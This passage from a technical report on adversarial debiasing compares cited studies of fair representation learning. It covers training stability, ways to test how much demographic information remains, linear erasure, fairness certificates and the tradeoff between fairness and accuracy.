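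Roy and Boddeti studied whether changing the encoder's objective would help. They gave the encoder, task head and adversary one weight each and made every input identical, so there was nothing to learn or hide and only the training dynamics mattered. With the task head's weight at zero, the original objective made the encoder and adversary rotate around the equilibrium. They converged when the encoder instead maximised the entropy of the adversary's prediction, as expected, since that objective stops changing the encoder once the adversary is uncertain. But the result depends on the form of the adversary, because both objectives converged when the adversary used the square of h.

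Roy and Boddeti also describe the equilibrium, where the encoder can meet both of its objectives if the attribute and the label are unrelated. If they are related, as gender and beards are, λ determines the compromise between the objectives.

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the projection update, prove what a settled run would mean for an adversary that receives the model's output. Let L_A(W, U) be the adversary's loss, where W stands for the main model's weights and U for the adversary's. The proposition assumes that L_A is smooth, convex in U and concave in W. A convex function curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl, and a concave one curves downwards. It also assumes that some weights W₀ make the model give everyone the same output, and that some weights U₀ make the adversary ignore the output in the best possible way. If the two networks converge to W\* and U\*, then

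L_A(W\*, U\*) = L_A(W\*, U₀)

so the adversary gains nothing from seeing the output.

The proof chains together four comparisons:

- L_A(W\*, U₀) ≥ L_A(W\*, U\*), because a converged adversary can't improve by switching to U₀.
- L_A(W\*, U\*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U\*), because a converged main model can't raise the adversary's loss by moving to W₀.
- L_A(W₀, U\*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U₀), because ignoring a constant output is the best an adversary can do.
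- L_A(W₀, U₀) = L_A(W\*, U₀), because the output doesn't affect an adversary that ignores it.

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all the terms are equal.

Neural networks break the convex-concave assumption, as Zhang and colleagues concede in a footnote. More basically, the proposition assumes convergence and doesn't prove it. The game L = wu satisfies every other condition, since it is linear in each variable and therefore both convex and concave in each, but simultaneous gradient steps still spiral outwards.

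### Raising λ

With plain gradient reversal, a fixed λ leaves some of the attribute in h whenever the attribute helps with the task. The encoder comes to rest where the two gradients cancel, even if the adversary can still learn something. Suppose that in the game with curvature c the task loss also falls by g for each unit of w. The encoder then settles at

w = cg/λ

Doubling λ halves the remaining signal, but no finite λ removes it. By contrast, the projection update removes the part of the task gradient that works against suppression, so it can converge only where the adversary's gradient is zero.

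If λ is large at the start, before the task head has learned anything useful, the encoder may lower its objective fastest by making h the same for everyone. Raising λ gradually lets the encoder learn the task first.

Zhang and colleagues used a schedule on the Adult census data to counter local minima, points where no small change helps but a better solution exists elsewhere. They set α, their version of λ, to √t at step t and made the main model's step size proportional to 1/t. Between steps 100 and 10,000, α rises from 10 to 100 while the step size falls by a factor of 100, so the adversary's part of each step shrinks by a factor of 10. The pressure to remove the attribute therefore grows relative to the task without making the steps larger. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for runs without the schedule.

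Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague let the measured fairness gap set λ. After each pass through the data, they calculate the ratio of the lower group's positive rate to the higher group's and compare it with a target:

λ ← λ + 0.04 × (target − ratio) / target

If the target is 0.9 and the ratio is 0.45, λ rises by 0.02. If the ratio exceeds the target, λ falls. Its value is kept between 0.1 and 1, and it ended between 0.21 and 0.49 in the experiments.

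They conclude that their system consistently outperforms the alternatives, but their results don't support this. On 4,442 applications, their model trained with Adam, a common optimiser, was 74.9% accurate and had a ratio of 86% for low-income applicants. An ordinary network with an adversary was less accurate (72.6%) but had a ratio of 98%. Their model also uses a different kind of network, which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single number, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the λ rule.

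Increasing λ can make a model more biased. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, varied λ on tweets labelled by sentiment and dialect. As λ increased from 0.01 to about 1, accuracy rose for both groups and the gaps between them shrank. Above about 16, the model became more biased again. Elazar and Goldberg also saw training fail at high λ. It is safer to test powers of ten, then finer steps around the best value, than to assume that a larger λ removes more demographic signal.

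### Optimisers and adversary size

Plain gradient descent updates the weights using only the current gradient. Momentum also uses earlier gradients, and Adam does this while adjusting the step size for each weight. Momentum and Adam usually speed up ordinary training, but when training follows a circular path, the earlier gradients point in a direction that no longer helps. In Acuna and colleagues' experiments, plain gradient descent was the most stable of the three and Adam was the least stable, diverging at learning rates above 0.001. Adam can still work at low rates, and Roy and Boddeti used it at 0.0001 in several experiments.

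Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague compared Adam with Optimistic Adam, which uses the previous gradient to anticipate the next one, and ADOPT, which changes Adam's update to give it better convergence guarantees. The ratios below are for low-income applicants, and a ratio of 100% means equal positive rates.

| Optimiser | Accuracy, 4,442 applications | Ratio | Accuracy, 26,243 applications | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
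| Adam | 74.9% | 86% | 82.4% | 84% |
| Optimistic Adam | 74.5% | 90% | 81.7% | 99% |
| ADOPT | 74.6% | 89% | 82.5% | 99% |

Both variants look fairer than Adam with little or no loss of accuracy, but the figures have no error bars, and some conflict. On the larger dataset, a ratio of 99.25% with ADOPT means the groups' positive rates differ by at most 0.75 percentage points, yet the paper also reports a gap of 3.2 points.

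Separate optimisers let engineers control how quickly each network learns, but there is no agreement on which should be faster. Han and colleagues gave the main model a learning rate ten times the adversary's, while Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague, using a smaller dataset, gave the adversary the higher rate. Roy and Boddeti, in an image experiment, trained the encoder with momentum and the adversary with Adam. The right ratio depends on the data and the networks, so it is better to watch the adversary's loss. If the adversary learns nothing while a new attacker trained on the same frozen h succeeds, the adversary needs a higher learning rate or more steps.

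The adversary's size should depend on its input. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when the label and the attribute are both categories, a very simple adversary is enough, however complex the main model is, because the adversary receives only the model's output. Fairlearn's examples use three hidden units for the adversary and 50 or 200 for the main model. An adversary that takes the representation h as input needs more capacity, because h can encode the attribute in combinations of many numbers. Han and colleagues used three layers, with 256 units in each hidden layer.

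### Several adversaries at once

One adversary may rely on a few cues and miss others, and which cues it finds can depend on its initial weights. Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by making it larger, changing the weight given to its loss, restarting it at intervals, and training several adversaries at once. According to Han and colleagues, using several adversaries worked best, but the adversaries can still learn much the same thing.

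Han and colleagues therefore add a penalty for overlap. Each adversary computes its own hidden features from h, and the penalty is the sum of the squared products between different adversaries' features. The penalty is zero when the features are orthogonal, meaning they don't overlap, so it pushes each adversary to predict the attribute in a different way. Each method's results are averages over ten random seeds, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

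| Method | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in true negative rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 71.6 ± 0.1 | 31.8 ± 0.3 | 48.4 ± 0.3 |
| One adversary | 74.3 ± 0.4 | 13.0 ± 3.8 | 28.6 ± 3.6 |
| Three adversaries | 74.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 3.5 | 31.8 ± 3.2 |
| Three adversaries with the penalty | 74.5 ± 0.3 | 8.4 ± 1.8 | 24.7 ± 2.1 |

Adding adversaries without the penalty made little difference. With the penalty, the gaps shrank and varied about half as much between seeds. Using five or eight adversaries instead of three didn't help much. The penalty's weight needs tuning because the adversaries can also lower the penalty by shrinking their features toward zero. If the weight is too high, they learn too little and the gaps widen again.

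Debiasing raised accuracy because dialect was linked to sentiment only in the training tweets, so a model that ignored dialect had an advantage on the test tweets. Even the best method left a 25-point gap in true negative rates, and it barely reduced how well a new attacker could predict dialect from h.

### When to stop and which model to keep

The attribute signal can fall and then rise again, so the last model of a run isn't necessarily the best, and the losses alone aren't enough to identify the best one. Fairlearn recommends training slowly, keeping the two losses balanced and checking validation results every few steps. It also found networks with one hidden layer easier to train than deeper ones on some tabular datasets.

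Fairlearn's worked example on the Adult data shows how much these choices matter. With default settings, the model predicted a low income for 98% of women and 48% of men. This 49-point gap is more than twice the 19-point gap that Beutel and colleagues measured on the same data without an adversary, so training with the default settings probably made the disparity worse.

The tuned version sets α to 0.3√t, lowers the learning rate by 0.5% at every step and checks the model every 50 steps. It stops early only if all of these conditions hold:

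- The gap in positive rates is below 3 points.
- Accuracy is above 80%.
- The model gives the positive prediction to between 1% and 99% of people.

The last condition detects mode collapse, where the model gives nearly everyone the same answer. It is necessary because giving everyone the same answer leaves no gap between groups and would still be right about three quarters of the time on the Adult data.

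Tuning reduced the gap to 12.7 points, with an accuracy of 80.1%. But the gap was still four times the target and had changed direction, with the model now predicting a low income for 87% of men and 74% of women. One likely reason is that the learning rate falls below 1% of its starting value within 1,000 steps, so later steps change very little. A slower decay might have worked better. The example also uses the test data for its checks, which would make the final results look too good in a real project.

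Errors in validation labels can also lead to choosing the wrong model. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline parts of face photographs and deliberately shrank the training outlines for some of the women. When they raised the share of altered outlines from half to three quarters, the gap in performance between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points measured against the altered outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 measured against the correct ones. Adversarial training didn't help when half the outlines were altered, as the true gap was 6.7 points with gradient reversal and 5.5 without it. A small validation set with carefully checked labels can be more useful here than further tuning.

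### Symptoms, causes and remedies

Chance here means the accuracy of always guessing the most common group or label, which can be well above 50%.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The adversary is at chance from the start | It has had no warm-up, is too small or learns too slowly, or one group dominates its data. It is also possible that h contains little of the attribute. | Freeze the encoder and train a larger adversary on balanced groups. If it succeeds, use more adversary steps or a higher adversary learning rate. If it fails too, h may need little debiasing. |
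| Task accuracy collapses to chance | λ is too high or rises too early, or the learning rate is too large, and the model gives everyone the same prediction. | Return to the last good saved model, lower λ and the learning rate, and raise λ more slowly. Track the rate of positive predictions. |
| The losses oscillate | Simultaneous steps, momentum or a learning rate above the stable limit make the networks circle the equilibrium. | Alternate the updates, lower the learning rates and try more adversary steps. If this fails, try the maximum-entropy objective or Runge–Kutta steps. |
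| Results differ widely between random seeds | The adversary finds different cues in each run, the run stops at different points of a cycle, or the smallest group has too few examples. | Use several adversaries with an overlap penalty, collect more labels for small groups, and save models regularly. Report the average and spread over at least five to ten seeds. |
| The adversary stays almost perfect and h hardly changes | It is so confident that its reversed gradient is close to zero, or λ is too small. | Use fewer adversary steps or the confusion loss, or raise λ. |
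| The attribute becomes easier to predict as λ rises | The code reverses the gradient twice, or the encoder has pushed the groups past each other. | Check the sign on a single batch, then update the adversary more often. |

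## Testing whether demographic information remains

If the adversary predicts the attribute no better than chance at the end of training, that is weak evidence that the demographic information is gone. The encoder was trained to make that particular network fail, using its gradient at every step, and another network may still be able to predict the attribute.

Suppose h consists of two numbers and the adversary currently uses only the first. The encoder can make the adversary's predictions no better than chance by setting the first number to zero for everyone, even if the second is 1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B. The adversary is then right half the time, while a new predictor trained on the same h would soon be right every time. With more training, the adversary would learn to use the second number and the encoder would change in response, but training may stop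 before this happens.

The better test is to train a new predictor, called an attacker, after the main model is finished. Because the main model no longer changes, the attacker can learn whatever its design allows.

### New attackers on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg measured how much attackers' accuracy can differ from adversaries'. They trained encoders to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The protected attributes were race, gender and age. An earlier model had inferred the race labels from Twitter users' locations and words, so those labels mostly reflect dialect. Annotators had taken the gender and age labels, which covered 436 people, largely from LinkedIn profiles.

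Each dataset had at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for validation. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the task labels and the attribute, so chance accuracy was 50% for both. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was close to 50% on every dataset. They then froze each encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets.

| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary | Attacker's accuracy, with adversary |
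| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage in the first row, but only about a sixth of the gender leakage. In the first row, the attacker scored 56.0% and the adversary 49.0%, although the attacker was no larger and had no extra data.

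If a vendor approved everyone whom the attacker with 63.1% accuracy assigned to one group, the two groups' approval rates would differ by 26 points.

One possible explanation is overfitting, where the encoder learns to remove demographic information only from the tweets it trained on. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training attackers on 90% of the training tweets and testing them on the other 10%. The attackers still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the encoder had not removed all the demographic information even from its own training data. On 166,000 tweets not used in training, the attacker for sentiment and race scored 59.7%, higher than before.

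Rare words may explain part of the leakage, because the encoder has few training examples from which to learn to remove their association with a group. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment and race experiment ten times and collected the tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers classified the same way. The words in those tweets were significantly rarer in the training data than the words in tweets on which the attackers split evenly.

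### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to close the gap by strengthening the adversary. The table gives the attacker's accuracy, with ranges where they tried several settings. The race column is for the sentiment task, and the other two are for the mention task. A score below 50% counts as the same distance above 50%, because reversing the attacker's answers would give that accuracy.

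| Adversary | Race | Gender | Age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Standard (300 hidden units, λ = 1) | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger (500 to 8,000 hidden units) | 56.2–58.1% | 55.4–58.9% | 54.3–60.2% |
| Higher λ (1.5 to 5) | 57.3–60.2%, failed at 5 | 54.9–57.2% | 53.2–58.5% |
| Five adversaries at once | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

Larger adversaries never helped with race. For age, the adversary with 500 hidden units was the best of the larger ones, and the one with 5,000 left more leakage than training without any adversary. Training with five adversaries gave the most consistent improvement. With 10,000 validation tweets, sampling error is about plus or minus one percentage point, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

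Stronger adversaries also made the main task harder to learn. With λ = 5, the sentiment model never got above 50% accuracy. With five adversaries, task accuracy stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten the model could not learn the main task. Combining the remedies brought no further improvement.

More demographic information remained when the attribute was linked to the task, as it often is in practice. Elazar and Goldberg built a second sentiment dataset in which race matched sentiment 80% of the time, as in Han and colleagues' tweets. Attackers predicted race with 73.5% accuracy without an adversary and 60.6% with the standard one. Their accuracy was higher with larger adversaries (63.8% to 69.4%) and fell to 58.6% with five adversaries together.

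### Patterns peculiar to one sample

An attacker can also learn patterns that have little to do with demographics. The gender and age data contain up to 1,000 tweets from each author, so an attacker may learn individual authors' habits. If the same authors appear in its training and test data, recognising them can be mistaken for detecting gender.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the attackers on authors who were not in the training data. After adversarial training, the attackers scored 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age, lower than in the original experiment but still significantly above chance.

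Barrett and colleagues then applied the same attackers to new Twitter users, blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. Most scores were between 48% and 53%. The main exception was age in blogs, at 55.1%. Even when the model was trained without an adversary, an attacker that predicted age with 67.9% accuracy for new authors in the original dataset was only about 51% accurate elsewhere. They conclude that the leakage was specific to one sample and would not bias the model's decisions on new samples.

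The first part of that conclusion is well supported for gender and age, but the second is too strong. Barrett and colleagues showed that the old cues did not carry over to the new sources, but they did not retrain their attackers on those sources. Hotel reviews may contain other cues that an attacker trained on reviews, or a company that trained a new task head on them, could find.

They also did not test race, where the evidence is stronger. Accidental patterns in the training tweets can't explain an accuracy of 59.7% on 166,000 unseen tweets. But the unseen tweets came from the same collection, and the same model had inferred their labels partly from the words. The result shows that information about dialect survived adversarial training and would be available for new tweets of the same kind, but not how well an attacker could predict self-reported race or perform on text from another source.

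### A test protocol

The protocol below combines these lessons with the design of *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested representations of faces and chest X-rays.

1. Freeze the encoder and compute h for people who played no part in training the encoder or the adversary.
2. Divide these people into training, validation and test sets for the attackers. Keep everything from one person in the same set.
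3. Train several kinds of attacker, such as a logistic regression, a tree-based model and neural networks at least as large as the adversary. Choose the best one on the validation set.
4. Balance the protected groups within each true label, for both training and testing the attackers.
5. Run the same attackers on a model trained without an adversary, and again with the attribute labels randomly shuffled.
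6. Report the best attacker's accuracy on the test set with a confidence interval.
7. Measure the gaps in approval rates and error rates in the model's actual decisions.
8. When the model moves to a new population or source of data, train new attackers there and repeat the test.

Without the balancing in step 4, an attacker can score well by recovering only the task label. In Elazar and Goldberg's unbalanced dataset, an attacker could predict race with 80% accuracy from sentiment alone, so they trained and tested their attackers on balanced data. But balancing within labels tests only for equalized odds, so a test for demographic parity should also use data with each group's real mix of labels.

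The shuffled labels in step 5 show how well the attackers can score by chance. In Barrett and colleagues' data, those scores ranged from 49.5% to 50.3%. Chance scores can vary much more when one combination of attribute and label is rare. In their X-ray data, He and colleagues counted an AUROC score as leakage only if it was above 0.578 (chance is 0.5).

The confidence interval for an attacker's score depends mainly on the number of people in the test set. With 1,000 people in balanced groups, it extends about three percentage points either way, so a score of 52% is compatible with chance. Distinguishing 51% from 50% takes nearly 10,000 people. Ten thousand tweets from a few dozen authors provide much less information than that, because one author's tweets resemble each other. The interval should therefore be computed by resampling people, keeping each person's tweets together, as He and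 colleagues did with patients.

A successful attacker proves that h contains information about the attribute, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that h contains none, because a different attacker or more data might still reveal some.

### Description-length probing

Accuracy doesn't measure how easily an attacker can find the information. One attacker may need data from 100 people to reach 90% and another may need 10,000, but a test that trains both on 20,000 would score them equally. Description-length probing measures this effort as well as accuracy. It calculates how many bits it would take to send the attribute labels to a receiver who already has everyone's h.

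The usual version divides the data into blocks of increasing size:

1. Send the first block's labels at the cost of guessing, which is one bit each for two equally likely groups.
2. Train a probe, which is another name for an attacker, on all the labels sent so far.
3. Use its probabilities to send the next block. Each label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the true group.
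4. Repeat until no labels are left, and add up the bits.

Suppose the labels of 800 people are sent in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. In one representation the attribute is easy to find, and a probe trained on the first 100 people gives every remaining true label a probability of 0.9. Each of those labels takes about 0.15 bits, for a total of about 206 bits. In another representation the attribute is harder to find, and the probe gives each true label a probability of 0.5 until it has trained on 400 people, then 0.9. The total is about 461 bits. A representation with no information about the attribute would need 800 bits. An accuracy test on the finished probes would not distinguish the first two cases.

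Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, used this measure to test their Adversarial Scrubber. The method places a small network, the scrubber, between a BERT language model and the task head, and trains both BERT and the scrubber to make the adversary uncertain. The table compares the scrubber's output with that of a BERT model trained only on the task. The probe is scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. Guessing between two equal groups gives an F1 of about 50. Code lengths grow with the amount of data, so they can be compared only within a row.

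| Data and attribute | Probe's F1, no adversary | Probe's F1, scrubbed | Code length, no adversary | Code length, scrubbed | Task F1, no adversary | Task F1, scrubbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets, race | 81.7 | 58.2 | 176.2 | 290.6 | 76.9 | 72.9 |
| Tweets, gender | 68.6 | 48.6 | 267.6 | 313.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| Tweets, age | 59.0 | 50.5 | 295.4 | 315.1 | 89.3 | 89.2 |
| Biographies, gender | 62.3 | 57.1 | 448.9 | 449.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

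For the tweets, the scrubbed representation did better on both measures. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe the probes' scores as close to random, which is accurate for gender and age but not for race. On race, the scrubbed representation leaked 8.2 points above chance, compared with 4.8 for Elazar and Goldberg's best model. However, it started from a stronger language model that had leaked far more, at 31.2 points compared with 14.5 for Elazar and Goldberg's starting model.

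The two measures can lead to different conclusions. In the biographies, the probe's score fell by five points while the code length hardly changed. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also tested the language model's output before it reached the scrubber. With an adversary, the probe's score for age was higher there than without one (62.4 against 59.0), but the code was also longer (302.8 against 295.4). Age had become harder to learn from small samples, but a probe with plenty of data could predict it better. That might be acceptable if the concern is an attacker with few labels, but not if the representation will be published.

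A longer code doesn't prove that information is gone, either. The length depends on the probe, and a better probe could shorten it.

### Leakage and unequal decisions

Even a perfect measure of leakage would not say whether the model's decisions are fair.

A model can leak group membership completely and still treat the groups equally. Suppose h includes a number that is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and the task head gives it a weight of zero. An attacker can predict the group perfectly from h, but the number doesn't affect any decision. Similarly, Han and colleagues' three penalised adversaries narrowed the gaps between groups but left dialect almost as easy to predict from h.

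The reverse is possible too. Suppose h is a single bit, approve or refuse, and the invented lender from earlier now decides as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 45 of 60 | 30 of 30 |
| Approved, among those who would not | 0 of 40 | 15 of 70 |
| Approved in all | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

The approval rates are equal, so no attacker can guess the group from h alone with better than 50% accuracy. But the model refuses a quarter of the people in group A who would repay, and none of those in group B. It therefore satisfies demographic parity but violates equalized odds. An attacker who also knows the true labels can detect this by looking only at people who would repay. If equal numbers of them come from each group, guessing A for everyone refused and B for everyone approved is right 62.5% of the time.

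He and colleagues found the same pattern in X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. Most patients with tubes had collapsed lungs, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After the researchers removed linear information about tubes from the representation, an attacker still scored 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, so the representation contained information about tubes beyond the diagnosis. The best attacker's overall score of 0.804 didn't show this because it was lower than the score from the diagnosis alone.

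### Linear erasure

Some methods rely on a proof instead of training networks against each other. Linear erasure edits a finished representation, h, so that no linear predictor (one based on a weighted sum of the numbers in h) can predict the attribute from it. An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until new linear classifiers fail. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) groups INLP with RLACE, which is closer to adversarial debiasing because it trains a linear predictor against a linear edit that can remove only a limited number of directions.

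In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found an exact solution that requires no iteration or adversarial training. They prove that a linear predictor can get no information about the attribute from h if and only if the average h is the same in every group.

If every group has the same average h, a linear predictor can't beat one that ignores h and gives everyone the same answer. The usual losses are convex, so a predictor's average loss over a group is at least the loss it would have on the group's average score. A linear predictor's average score depends only on the group's average h, so it is the same for every group, and giving everyone that score would do at least as well.

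LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while changing h as little as possible, measured by the average squared change:

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − average h)

W rescales the representation so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P picks out the part correlated with the attribute, which is a single direction when there are two groups. W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from h.

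LEACE's guarantee covers convex losses, but not yes-or-no decisions made by applying a threshold to a score. Two groups with the same average score can still have different approval rates. Suppose the representation h is a single number. In group A, h is 1 for 80% of people and −4 for the rest. In group B, h is −1 for 80% and 4 for the rest. Both groups average zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but a lender that approves everyone with a positive h approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

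Nonlinear attackers are a larger problem. He and colleagues applied LEACE to photographs of faces, using four vision models and 85 pairs of features, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with one feature as the task and the other as the attribute. They ran three tests on the result:

| Attacker | AUROC after LEACE |
| --- | --- |
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
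| Small neural network, tested on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The first score is 0.5 by construction and doesn't measure how well the erasure works on new people. The second is slightly above chance because LEACE estimates the groups' averages from a sample. The third shows that a network that combines the numbers in h nonlinearly could still recover most of the information. LEACE is therefore suitable when every later model will be linear, but it can't replace adversarial training when later users may train neural networks.

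LEACE also equalizes group averages across the whole population, so it can leave group information among people who share a true label. He and colleagues adapted it to equalize the averages within each label instead. On the X-rays, the adapted version left about as much information about tubes among patients with the same diagnosis as ordinary LEACE did (an AUROC of 0.767 against 0.771). But it let a linear model detect collapsed lungs much better, with an AUROC of 0.865 compared with 0.731 after ordinary LEACE and 0.907 before any erasure.

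### Certificates for any later classifier

A certificate gives an upper limit on the unfairness of any classifier trained on h, including nonlinear ones. An attacker gives only a lower limit, because a stronger attacker may exist. Madras and colleagues' bound is an upper limit, but it assumes an optimal adversary. Nobody can compute that adversary for an ordinary neural encoder, because almost every person has a slightly different h and there is no way to count how often each value occurs in each group.

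*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) gets around this by limiting h to a small number of values. Its encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into cells by their features, and everyone in a cell gets the same h. Training favors cells that are informative about the label but contain an even mix of the groups.

With cells, the optimal attacker is easy to work out: for each cell, it guesses whichever group has the larger share of its members there. For example:

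| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of group A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of group B | 30% | 30% | 40% |

This attacker guesses A in cell 1 and B in cell 3, and its guess in cell 2 makes no difference. If it guesses A there, it identifies 80% of group A and 40% of group B correctly. By Madras and colleagues' bound, the largest possible gap in positive predictions is 80% + 40% − 100%, or 20 points. A vendor would reach that gap by approving only the people in cell 1.

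In practice the shares are estimated from a sample, so Jovanović and colleagues replace them with upper confidence limits. These limits allow for error in the groups' overall sizes, the mix within each cell and how common each cell is, and they keep the total chance of a mistake to 5%. The certificate holds for any later classifier and any data distribution, provided the people in the sample are drawn independently from the population where the representation will be used.

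In one test on health insurance records, with age as the attribute, a classifier trained on the cells was 79.3% accurate and had a gap of 26.2 points, below the certificate of 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers of various kinds on the same cells, half of them to maximise the gap. Some had much larger gaps than the first classifier, but all were below the certificate.

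The certificates can be loose. When the same team reused representations for five new health tasks and kept the measured gap to at most 5 points, the certificates ranged from 12 to 57 points. More data makes them tighter. Grouping people into cells also discards information, and the best accuracy was up to 1.5 points below that of an unrestricted model.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* presents a method called FRG that lets users set the limit in advance. They choose ε, the largest acceptable gap, and δ, the acceptable probability of exceeding it. FRG then works in four stages:

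1. Set aside part of the data for a final test.
2. Train an encoder on the rest, aiming for a gap safely below ε.
3. Freeze the encoder and train a new adversary on its representations.
4. Apply the adversary to the data set aside, and calculate an upper confidence limit on its gap. Release the encoder if the limit is at most ε. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

If an encoder fails the test, FRG does not test another one on the same data, because with enough attempts an unfair encoder would eventually pass by luck.

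The researchers tested FRG on three datasets, with δ at 10% and 20 different training samples for each setting. It stayed within ε in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Several other methods, including Madras and colleagues', met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. FARE also stayed within the limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than ε, and FRG's task predictions tended to be better when ε was small. With only 20 runs per setting, even zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 14%.

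A strict limit can leave little useful information. With ε at 3.5 points and δ at 1% on the Adult census data, FRG found no solution at some settings of its safety margin. At other settings it found one, but a classifier trained on the result predicted income with an AUROC of at most 0.59.

FRG's guarantee is also weaker than FARE's because its proof assumes that the adversary in stage 3 is optimal, when in practice the adversary is an ordinary trained network. The confidence limit covers sampling error but not the possibility that a better attacker exists. The researchers tried to avoid the assumption with a bound based on mutual information, but it was so conservative that the representations lost much of their predictive value. However, FRG can use any neural encoder, whereas FARE's stronger guarantee requires a representation with a limited number of values.

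## What fairness costs in accuracy, and how other methods compare

Removing the protected attribute from a representation may also remove information useful to the task head. When base rates differ between groups, demographic parity makes some loss of accuracy unavoidable. Any further loss depends on the data, the method and how well training goes.

### Zhao and Gordon's theorem

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how large the unavoidable part is. For two groups and any classifier that makes yes-or-no predictions,

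error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ difference in base rates − demographic-parity gap

To prove it, write p for a group's base rate and q for its rate of positive predictions. A classifier that makes no errors gives each group exactly as many positive predictions as the group has positive labels. Each error changes that number by one, so q can differ from p by at most the group's error rate:

|p_A − q_A| ≤ error rate in A

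|q_B − p_B| ≤ error rate in B

Going from p_A to p_B by way of q_A and q_B can't be shorter than going directly, so

|p_A − p_B| ≤ |p_A − q_A| + |q_A − q_B| + |q_B − p_B|

The left side is the difference in base rates, and the middle term on the right is the parity gap. The other two terms are no larger than the error rates, so replacing them with the error rates gives the theorem.

In the invented lender's data, 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay. Under exact parity, the two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least 30 percentage points. The lender that approves 45 people in each group reaches this minimum, with 15 errors in A and 15 in B. A lender that knew who would repay could not reduce the total, but it could distribute the errors differently. If it approved 60 people in each group, it could judge everyone in A correctly but would wrongly approve 30 people in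 B. If it approved 30 in each, it could judge everyone in B correctly but would refuse 30 people in A who would have repaid.

The theorem weights the two groups equally, whereas overall accuracy weights each person equally. A model trained for overall accuracy therefore does best when the errors fall in the smaller group. Zhao and Gordon warn that the overall error can be small even when the error for a minority is large.

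The floor also applies to representations. Madras and colleagues showed that the best attacker's group-normalized score is at least as large as the parity gap of any classifier that uses h, so the theorem still holds if that score replaces the gap. A data owner who publishes a thoroughly cleaned representation therefore imposes the floor on every later task in which base rates differ, even where nobody wanted parity.

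### The cost on the Adult data

Zhao and Gordon then measured the loss in accuracy on the Adult census records, with sex as the protected attribute. In their data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn over $50,000, a difference of 19.7 percentage points. The adversary took the last hidden layer of a four-layer network as its input. They trained the system with four values of the adversary weight ρ (called λ elsewhere in this report) and kept all other settings the same.

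They published the sum of the two groups' error rates and the difference between them. The separate rates below are calculated from those two numbers. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| ρ | Overall error | Men's error | Women's error | Sum of the two | Parity gap | Lowest possible sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 15.7 | 19.5 | 8.0 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
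| 0.1 | 15.9 | 19.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 | 19.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 9.0 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 9.5 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 23.6 | 12.4 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

Most of the reduction in the parity gap came with little loss of accuracy. With ρ at 5, the gap was 15.7 points smaller than without an adversary, and overall error was 0.9 points higher. Raising ρ to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by a further 0.4 points, a change within sampling error for a test set of 15,060 people.

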